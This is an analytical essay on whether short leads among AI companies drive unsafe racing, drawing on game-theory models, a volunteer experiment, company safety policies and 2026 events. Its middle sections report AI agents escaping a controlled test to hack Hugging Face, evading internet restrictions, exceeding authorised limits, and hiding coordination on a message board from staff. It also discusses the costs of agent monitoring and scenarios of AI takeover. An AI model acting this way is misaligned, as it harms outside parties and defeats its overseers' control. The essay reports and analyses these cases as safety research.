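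Each of two companies advances at a constant speed until it decides to stop, and it cannot start again. The danger comes only from developing the technology, so once both have stopped, they can safely keep earning money from what they have built. A company has reason to continue as long as the percentage increase in its profit is larger than the chance of a disaster. If another month of development would raise its profit by 3 percent while the rival stood still, it continues when that month's chance of disaster is 2 percent and stops when the chance reaches 3 percent.

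If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point. A company that stops there knows its rival will notice and have no reason to go on either.

A close rival pushes that stopping point further out. Suppose two companies share a market in proportion to their capabilities. If both have a capability of 10, each has half the market. If one advances to 11, its share rises to 52.4 percent, which increases its sales by 4.8 percent. If its rival's capability were only 1, the same advance would raise its share from 90.9 to 91.7 percent and its sales by only 0.8 percent. The company with the equally capable rival would accept nearly six times as much danger for the same progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume a weaker version of this, that a rival's progress never reduces the proportional gain from a company's own progress, and find that competing companies always go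 at least as far as a monopolist would.

The model predicts much worse outcomes when there is a delay before a company learns that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing forever can become self-enforcing, and disaster is then certain. With a shorter delay, both companies eventually stop, but each prefers to stop second and may wait for proof that the other has stopped. They then race past the point where they would have stopped with perfect information, though by less as detection gets faster.

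Short leads probably make this problem worse. Suppose it takes three months to be confident that a rival has stopped, and a company is one month ahead. If the company stops and the rival does not, the company will have been behind for two months by the time it finds out. A company with a six-month lead could stop, wait for the evidence and still be ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that would both stop immediately if each were sure of the other, but that think their rival might never stop. With little trust, they always race until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection does not always help when trust is moderate, because it can encourage a company to wait and see what its rival does instead of stopping first.

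The assumption that stopping is permanent makes cooperation look easier than it would be. AI companies can restart training whenever they like, so a company that saw its rival stop would not know how long the pause would last.

### What changes when companies can copy

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company advances only through its own work. In the September model, a gap closes only if the leader advances more slowly than the follower. Adding imitation to that model changes the leader's calculation in a way that depends on who imitates.

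Suppose the only competitor is a dependent follower that immediately copies everything the leader does and cannot advance in any other way. The follower races when the leader races and slows down when the leader slows down. Racing therefore makes the leader's profit grow at *α* − *β* instead of *α*, and the leader will slow down by itself once the hazard exceeds the lower boundary, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). In the first column of the table, this happens at an annual risk of 13 percent instead of 29 percent. If the competitor is an independent rival, a company that expects it to keep racing will also race until the risk reaches 29 percent.

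A separate line of research, on how firms enter new markets, includes the cost of imitation in its models. *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2014) models two firms deciding when to enter a growing market, where copying the first product may cost less than inventing it. The firms either race to enter first or fight a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to pay to invent the product. Waiting is more likely when demand is hard to predict. In a later version, Billette de Villemeur and Ruble recommend that patent rules sometimes make imitation expensive enough to cause a race in markets with slow, steady growth. They expect firms to wait where demand grows quickly and unpredictably.

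Demand for AI has grown very quickly, so this theory seems to predict that AI companies will hold back and let others pay for new models. It does not describe the leading companies well, perhaps because it assumes that each firm enters the market only once. An AI company has to decide every few months whether to build a new model or wait, and one that always waited to copy would never have the newest model, which is what the highest-paying customers want. The theory fits the followers better. An open-weight developer can let OpenAI or Anthropic discover what works and then build it for less, but OpenAI and Anthropic cannot count on each other to go first.

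## How have companies and test subjects behaved when the gap was small?

Models of continual racing predict that close rivals will hurry, match each other's risks and find it hard to stop. There is little evidence on whether people behave this way. In one experiment, pairs of volunteers played rival companies with a few pounds at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic have made some revealing decisions with far more at stake, but usually for several reasons at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a small gap.

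### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them at random, with each playing a company racing the other's for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. Against a Safe rival, it earned 2.4 points while Safe development earned 1, and against an Unsafe rival, it earned 2 while Safe development earned 0.6.

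The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps then won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

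The table gives a player's expected points in a game of nine rounds, the average length under these rules.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
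| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A single Unsafe choice against a Safe rival puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Players therefore have a strong reason to take at least a little risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither hypothesis. The 338 participants in the main analysis chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk. At that rate, a winner in the 90 percent group would lose everything about half the time. But a player who always chose Safe would almost certainly have lost the race to a typical rival, which may be why the size of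 the risk had so little effect.

The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how people had played. Its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a small but statistically significant difference from the other groups.

The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns the researchers did not predict. Fernández Domingos and Han used logistic regression to test whether players responded to the rival's previous choice and to their own position in the race. In this method, a coefficient *b* multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by exp(*b*).

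| Analysis | Effect of the rival's last choice being Unsafe | Effect of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | +0.863 (*p* < 0.001) | +0.106 (*p* < 0.1) |
| Simple, including the player's first choice | +0.832 (*p* < 0.001) | +0.065 (not significant) |
| With interactions | +0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) |
| With interactions, including the player's first choice | +0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) |
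| Preregistered model, in which some pairs can be riskier than others throughout | +0.282 (*p* = 0.057) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |

Interactions let each effect depend on the other factors. In the last three rows, the effect of the rival's choice applies to a player who last chose Safe, and the effect of position applies to a pair who both chose Safe in the previous round.

The evidence that players copied each other is fairly good. A coefficient of about 0.6 means that someone who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time chooses it about 65 percent of the time after the rival has chosen it. The effect is less than half as large in the preregistered model and narrowly misses statistical significance. That model may be too strict, though, because players were matched at random, so a pair that took many risks together may have done so by copying each other.

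The evidence that falling behind made people take risks is much weaker. The effect is significant at the usual 5 percent level in only one of the five analyses, and it points slightly the other way in the two simple ones. It also depends on the player's previous choice. In the analysis with the significant result, being ahead was associated with less risk after the player had chosen Safe (−0.296) but slightly more after the player had chosen Unsafe (−0.296 + 0.466 = +0.170, if the rival had played Safe). "Falling behind drives unsafe development" is therefore too strong a summary. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the coefficients as causal effects, because each choice depends on everything both players did before.

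The experiment also differs from competition in AI. A player who finished half a step behind lost the entire prize, and players could not imitate each other's technology. Every pair started level, so the experiment cannot show whether a large initial gap would have made players more careful. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI accident could hurt everyone else.

### Hurrying after a rival

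OpenAI released o3-mini, a cheaper reasoning model, on 31 January 2025, eleven days after DeepSeek released R1. The timing is poor evidence that competition speeds up releases, because OpenAI had announced the model in December and said it would arrive around the end of January. Competition may well have moved other dates. After R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward.

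A clearer case came on 1 December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to his staff. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had taken the top score on Epoch AI's index on 18 November. Goldman (2025), writing in Fortune, linked the alarm to Gemini 3 and to stronger competition from Anthropic and Meta. Google had also declared a code red three years earlier, over ChatGPT.

According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), Altman called in a memo for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including AI agents and advertising. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) described the aims as faster responses, greater reliability and more personalisation. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. The model must have been almost finished when Altman sent the memo, which could have changed the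 release date but hardly the model itself.

Losing the lead almost certainly caused this reaction, since there was no security incident to explain it and OpenAI acted within two weeks. But the company mostly moved people between projects, and none of the stated aims required less safety testing. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, presented the code red as a way to make the company focus (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*). The delay to advertising was also short, and ChatGPT began showing adverts in February. The episode supports the claim that losing a lead makes a company hurry, but it is not evidence that OpenAI took more risks.

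Some evidence suggests that companies now spend less time on safety checks. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since GPT-4. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it changed how it tests to keep up with more frequent model improvements, which advances in reasoning had made possible, sometimes without a major new training run. Rivals' releases also give OpenAI a reason to release often, and it is hard to separate this from the technical reason.

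The time that companies hold back finished models fits the same pattern. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for nearly twice as long as Anthropic held back Mythos, and only Anthropic had close rivals at the time. But two cases cannot establish a trend, and even Anthropic's delay was much longer than a typical lead among the top companies, so it did not simply release the model as soon as it could.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

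Both companies have written their competitors into their safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In it, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and then meet three conditions:

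- It must judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must announce the change publicly.
- It must keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove it.

The argument for this clause would hold even if OpenAI were not competing for customers, because its safeguards prevent less harm when anyone can already get the same dangerous capability elsewhere. OpenAI included the third condition to avoid what it called "a race to the bottom on safety", so it also saw the danger of competition.

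That condition is a weak protection if the other developer has almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could meet it with only slightly more. If every company adopted the same rule, they could all relax towards the standard of the least careful. The other conditions might stop them, but OpenAI would decide whether the overall risk had risen. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework had singled out this clause. Its article also quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is concerned with extinction risks and funded Han's work on AI races.

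Short lags make it more likely that OpenAI could use the clause. People who download an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a capability that OpenAI protects could be available without safeguards about half a year later.

Anthropic went further in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its precautions to how dangerous its models are. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version of the policy, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

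Anthropic's policy is the most direct evidence that a small gap affects how a company approaches safety, because the rule depends on the size of the lead. Anthropic would rarely meet that condition, though. When the policy took effect, Google had held the top score on Epoch AI's index for five days, and the lead had changed hands three times since November.

However, Epoch AI's index covers only the models that companies let others test. If Cloutier and colleagues are right about when training ended, Anthropic already had Mythos in February, months before the public could use it. Anthropic may therefore have had a significant lead that outsiders could not see. It is hard to hold a company to a pause that depends on its lead if only the company knows the size of that lead.

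### The pauses of 2026

If small gaps always kept companies racing, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic should have stopped anything in the summer of 2026. Both did.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

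OpenAI gave two main causes for the pause in training, the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Its statements did not always give them the same weight. According to Forlini, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had paused training in response to the incident. A small gap would have given OpenAI a reason to carry on, so it cannot have caused the pause.

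The pause was also limited. OpenAI's 2025 framework had called for a halt to further development at the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI continued smaller training runs, product work and some work on Astra. It restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September. The two-week pause was about as long as the shortest leads among the top companies, so it set OpenAI back, but not enough to take it out of the leading group.

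Fortune also reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work, so the company was speeding up its research in one way while slowing part of its training. According to the same article, OpenAI had failed to disclose that a separate group of its agents had taken over a German wiki page. Rivals deciding whether to slow down would have to rely on announcements from a company that does not always report its problems.

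Competition might still have contributed to the incident that led to the pause. Before July, OpenAI closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest, and its agents had been leaving each other notes on a message board that staff did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that closely watching such records is "101 of agent monitoring", Forlini reported.

Under the new system, monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power that the monitored work needs. If that work determined the length of the release cycle, a 51-day cycle would take about ten days longer. A company whose lead lasts only weeks has a reason to avoid that delay. But OpenAI may instead have misjudged where the danger was, and it does not blame competition in its account.

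OpenAI stopped work again in September after an agent in a training run evaded restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to a different security incident, in which agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

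OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Holding back a finished model costs more than pausing training for two weeks because it directly gives up sales. However, customers are unlikely to trust an agent that exceeds its instructions, so the delay was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest.

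Anthropic also had security incidents, in which its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it announced that it had halted outside tests of hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses came only six months after it gave up its unconditional pledge to pause, so the written policy is a poor guide to how Anthropic behaves when something goes wrong. The timing may also have made pausing easier, because each company lost less ground by slowing down while the other was dealing with security problems too.

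These pauses count against a strong version of the argument for continual racing, in which competition never lets a company stop. They fit Fudenberg and Koh's models better, since companies in those models slow down once the danger is high enough. The hacking incidents showed the companies the danger and embarrassed them. It is less clear that a company would have stopped over a danger it only suspected, or one that fell mainly on other people.

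### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misdirected agents would do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

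Neither reason has to do with how close Anthropic's rivals were. Their closeness does show in what he proposed:

| Step | Who has to act | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees | Each company by itself | Committed to it at once |
| Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies in democratic countries, with help from governments | Asked others to join |
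| Coordinate with authoritarian governments | The United States and its allies | Asked governments to try |

Anthropic acted alone only on the step that does not slow it down much. Antitrust law gives companies a reason to wait on the second step, but a company worried about close rivals would also wait. Amodei had said in January that he would support a pause if everyone else joined it, so his view of what Anthropic should do alone had changed less than his view of the danger.

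He thought that even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to work on making AI systems behave as intended. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers by studying them, but he argued that there was now plenty to study.

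No company has a long enough lead to have that much time by itself. Amodei argued that coordination would let companies slow down without losing their commercial advantage or America's lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wanted tighter limits on chip exports to China and measures against unauthorised distillation. These would slow the followers and give the leaders more time.

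Amodei's motives may have been mixed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, noted that some readers saw the essay as marketing ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, though he took it at face value. A common speed limit also does the least harm to companies already in the lead, and Alberto thought OpenAI and Anthropic were so far ahead that others would struggle to catch them. If Alberto was right, Amodei was asking for a slowdown when it suited his company, but he could still be right about the danger.

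Rivals responded quickly. Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto, and Altman promised that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Competitors seem able to copy each other's precautions as well as their risks. In the experiment, too, players were less likely to choose Unsafe after a rival had played Safe. But the promise Altman matched did little to slow development, and the other companies' support did not immediately lead to a common limit. President Trump and China's leadership both rejected a slowdown.

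On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation based on five principles, including a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and had taken what he called first steps towards following the other principles voluntarily. He still thought stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

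He also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If so, a small gap has not always determined what the company does. But he is describing his own company, and to check the claim, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic could have released and when.

Amodei described how competition for staff can encourage caution. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This gives rivals a reason to match a precaution even when it slows them slightly. It probably works best for practices that are easy to adopt and visible, like outside evaluators, and less well for long delays.

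Critics thought the second essay did not go far enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, disagreed in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* about how much time was necessary. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as it could without losing to China, so the pace would still depend on how close China was.

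## Could a lead of a few months still be decisive?

Almost all the lags researchers have measured are between released models, during a period of fairly steady progress. A few months could matter more than those measurements suggest if a company has an unreleased model that is much further ahead, or if AI starts to speed up AI research, because four months of progress would then mean a far bigger difference in ability than it does now.

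### Models that outsiders never see

If a model has no outside users, followers cannot distill it or learn from watching what it does. They would have to rely on leaked ideas or steal the model. Selling a model only to a few vetted customers gives partial protection, because false accounts would be easier to spot.

Companies held back several strong models in 2026, including Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's delay, estimated at 114 days, was longer than two release cycles at the pace it and OpenAI were keeping. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3, but this kept less secret because other developers could already learn from the model's answers.

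A company can use a withheld model to write code and run experiments for the next one, so it may benefit from the model before selling it. But the reason for withholding the model can reduce this benefit. A model that exceeds its authorised limits, as GPT-6.1 Astra did in tests, would also be risky to use for research.

Fudenberg and Koh extended their model of pacing, in which companies slow down to the speed of safety progress, to include hidden capabilities. A company's new capability stays secret for a fixed lag, *L*, until it goes on sale and its rival learns of it. Suppose both companies agree to pace, and each threatens to race forever if it catches the other going faster. A company that cheats can race for the whole of *L* before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of *L*(1 − *g*), where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed. If the lag is four months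 and safety advances at half of racing speed, the lead is two months of racing. The rival then races too, but cannot go any faster than the cheater, so the lead lasts.

Secrecy makes no difference when the danger is very low, because companies race even when they can see each other, or when it is high enough that they can keep pacing however long the lag. In between, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough that a company gains less by cheating than by pacing.

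The table shows that limit, calculated from the invented profits used earlier. The calculation assumes that safety again advances at half the speed of racing and that companies value a profit one year away at 74 percent of the same profit today.

| Annual chance of a disaster above the safety threshold | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 13% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 14% | Under 3 months |
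| 15% | 7 months |
| 17% | 16 months |
| 20% | 31 months |
| 30% | Pacing can last at any lag |

On these numbers, a 114-day secret like Anthropic's would break an agreement to pace at a 14 percent risk but not at 15 percent. A few months of secrecy therefore matter only when the danger is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. They matter at higher risks too if companies care less about the future. If companies valued a profit one year away at 61 percent of the same profit today, the longest secret an agreement could survive at a 15 percent risk would fall from seven months to about three.

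The model probably understates the problem because it assumes that hidden capabilities earn nothing and endanger nobody until the company deploys them. Real companies use unreleased AI models in their research, and several of the security incidents of 2026 happened during tests and training runs.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could reassure its rivals by letting outside evaluators track its internal progress, which would shorten the lag. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could play this role. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they will come from several organisations. For this to work as it does in the model, rivals would have to learn the evaluators' findings soon enough to respond. Even then, openness would only make pacing possible, because it remains a stable outcome in the model for both companies to race, however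 short the lag is.

### The same four months during a takeoff

The takeoff in Gan's model, the period before AI outperforms human experts in every field, takes 18 months at full speed. Better models make research more productive, so by the end the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast. Companies also double their computing power every six months. Quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so this growth doubles the pace once a year. Together, the two effects make capability rise about 28 times as fast on the last day as on the first.

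The table applies Gan's formula to a leader and two followers that advance in exactly the same way but started later.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's progress | Follower one month behind | Follower four months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| 12 | 29% | 25% | 15% |
| 15 | 49% | 41% | 25% |
| 18 | 100% | 75% | 41% |

The leader needs about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. When the leader finishes, a follower still four months behind has covered 41 percent of the distance.

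Most of this gap comes from AI's contribution to research. The follower would be at 78 percent when the leader finished if progress were steady, and at 68 percent if computing power grew but better AI gave no help. The length of the takeoff matters much less. If it took 36 months instead of 18, the follower would be at 51 percent.

Copying would not help the follower much. The second half of the leader's progress takes three months, which is less time than open-weight developers have usually needed to match a single model. The leader would also have less reason to release its newest models if it expected to have something far better within weeks.

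A short lead could be valuable for safety at this stage. Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability index, which the leader crosses in those last three months. By Gan's figures, four extra months of safety research would reduce the danger at every later level by about 29 percent. A leader that paused for those four months would use up its whole lead and still face some danger from the model it already had.

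Gan's timetable is a scenario that draws on judgments by the AI Futures Project, not a forecast. The results in the table depend mostly on the assumption that research productivity rises tenfold. The project's own median forecasts for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, but it also allows a 10 percent chance that the stretch would take more than 3.6 years in one forecast and more than 15.5 years in another.

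### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI now does much of the work at the companies that build it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research Claude performs, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area.

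*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and grouped them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic was therefore using its own product to grade that product's contribution, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figures. Still, a jump from 1 to 26 percent in six months is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

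The larger difficulty is that the index measures who does the work, not how fast AI improves. By Amdahl's law, if Claude finished its 26 percent instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would take 74 percent as long, making it only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require 90 percent of the work to become instant. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that human code review had already become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

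However, research could speed up considerably before AI is fully autonomous. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic had overlooked this possibility in an earlier risk report. METR also argued that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys about how much AI helps.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated how strong the effect would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any more staff or chips. They describe two loops. In one, each improvement to algorithms makes the next one easier or harder to find. In the other, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds further improvements. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1 percent.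 Progress accelerates by itself when

(effect of existing algorithms on new discoveries) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on new discoveries) > 1

As an invented example, suppose the first effect is 0.4, because new ideas get harder to find, and the second is 0.5. If making an AI 1 percent more capable speeds up its discoveries by 1 percent, the total is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. If it speeds them up by 1.4 percent, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates.

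Cunningham and colleagues estimated that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Since coding agents appeared, the actual figure has been about 9 percent. These gains compound, so over 15 points, roughly a year of progress, productivity grows 3.6-fold at 9 percent a point and 8-fold at 15 percent.

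The 9 percent figure depends on how much engineers say AI helps them, which METR regards as hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation tentative and say the figure has been rising recently. The figure is evidence that AI was not yet improving itself in a self-sustaining way in September 2026, but it is weak evidence about 2027.

A company could also pull ahead only in narrow capabilities, such as making training more efficient, without getting much better at the broader work that customers pay for. It would then look dominant to AI researchers but might gain little commercially. Any bottleneck in people, data or computing power would slow the leader too.

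### Could a lead become permanent?

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as an example of a common view. An essay published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly argues that whichever of Washington and Beijing won would keep its advantage almost forever, so each side might launch an unsafe system to stop the other from deploying first. It calls this the "suicide region".

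A wide capability gap alone does not make a lead permanent. In Gan's timetable, the follower reaches the leader's finishing point four months later. To stay ahead permanently, the leader would have to keep improving at an accelerating pace or use those four months to stop the follower.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a decisive military advantage from superintelligence would require extremely rapid or discontinuous improvement, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement by running their own projects. The technology would also have to defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons. Rivals might interfere with a project if they could see early that it would succeed.

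They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would meet these conditions, and conclude that racing would then be self-defeating. The rapid improvement that would make a lead decisive would also make the system hardest to control. A state that expected to lose would also have reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project finished. They make an exception for a rival that believes it can still win, which requires a close race. Small gaps may therefore reduce both the risk of war and the certainty of victory.

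Much of this argument applies only to states, since companies cannot bomb each other's data centres. A company might instead use a short lead to buy up scarce chips, sign long contracts with customers or persuade a government to shut out its competitors. Most of these steps take longer than four months. Hacking is the most plausible exception, because a company or state with far better hacking tools could do serious damage within weeks without building anything.

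Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect other reasons for doubt. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think espionage, which lets rivals steal a model they cannot distill, would make any advantage short-lived. Sceptics also point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production. But Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, could make states quick to act in a crisis.

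*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that the first superintelligence would defeat any later one, and argues that mutual restraint can still be stable. Suppose winning with an AI that stays under control is worth *W*, losing control of it costs *D*, and the chance of losing control is *q*. If nobody builds it, both sides get 0. A side that builds it alone gets (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* on average, which is negative when

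*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

Above a certain risk of losing control, neither side wants to build superintelligence as long as it trusts the other not to. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is a 10 percent risk.

The length of a lead matters because it affects the value of winning. If a permanent lead made winning three times as valuable, the crossover would rise from 10 to 25 percent, and companies would race at levels of danger that would otherwise stop them. If imitation instead cut the value of winning to a third, the crossover would fall from 10 percent to below 4 percent. A company that believes a lead of a few months could become permanent will therefore accept much more risk than one that expects its rivals to catch up, even if both agree about how dangerous the technology is.

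### Signs that a lead is widening

The follower in Gan's timetable stays four months behind throughout, so counting the lag in months would miss the change the timetable shows. The gap in capability is more informative. If progress on Epoch AI's index doubled in speed, a six-month lag would equal about 15 points instead of 7 or 8. The table lists this gap and other signs.

| What to watch | Position in 2026 | Sign of a widening lead |
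|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best closed and open-weight models on Epoch AI's index | About 8 points, with a lag of four to six months | Points increase while months stay the same |
| Top score on the same index | Google and OpenAI traded it four times between November 2025 and March 2026 | One company keeps it through several rival releases |
| Time between the end of training and public release | About 114 days for Mythos, by one estimate | Leaders hold models back for longer |
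| Gain in research productivity per index point | About 9% | The figure approaches 15% |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% | The share keeps rising and human review stops being a bottleneck |

No single sign would show whether a lead of a few months is decisive. The share of research that Claude leads could keep rising while rivals automate their own work just as quickly, and a company might hold back a model because it is unsafe rather than because it is far ahead.

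Benchmark scores may also change late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number, similar to a disease's reproduction number, for how much of each improvement carries over into the next development cycle. If a company finds an improvement that its rival lacks and the number is 0.8, about a tenth of the advantage remains after ten cycles. If the number is 1.2, the advantage grows about sixfold. The number can rise above 1 before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can also be rapid while the number stays below 1.

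Only the companies have the information needed to measure this properly. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic plans to publish its own measurements regularly. The first set showed how much of the work Claude leads, which is close to the last of these, but not how much faster Anthropic's models were improving as a result.
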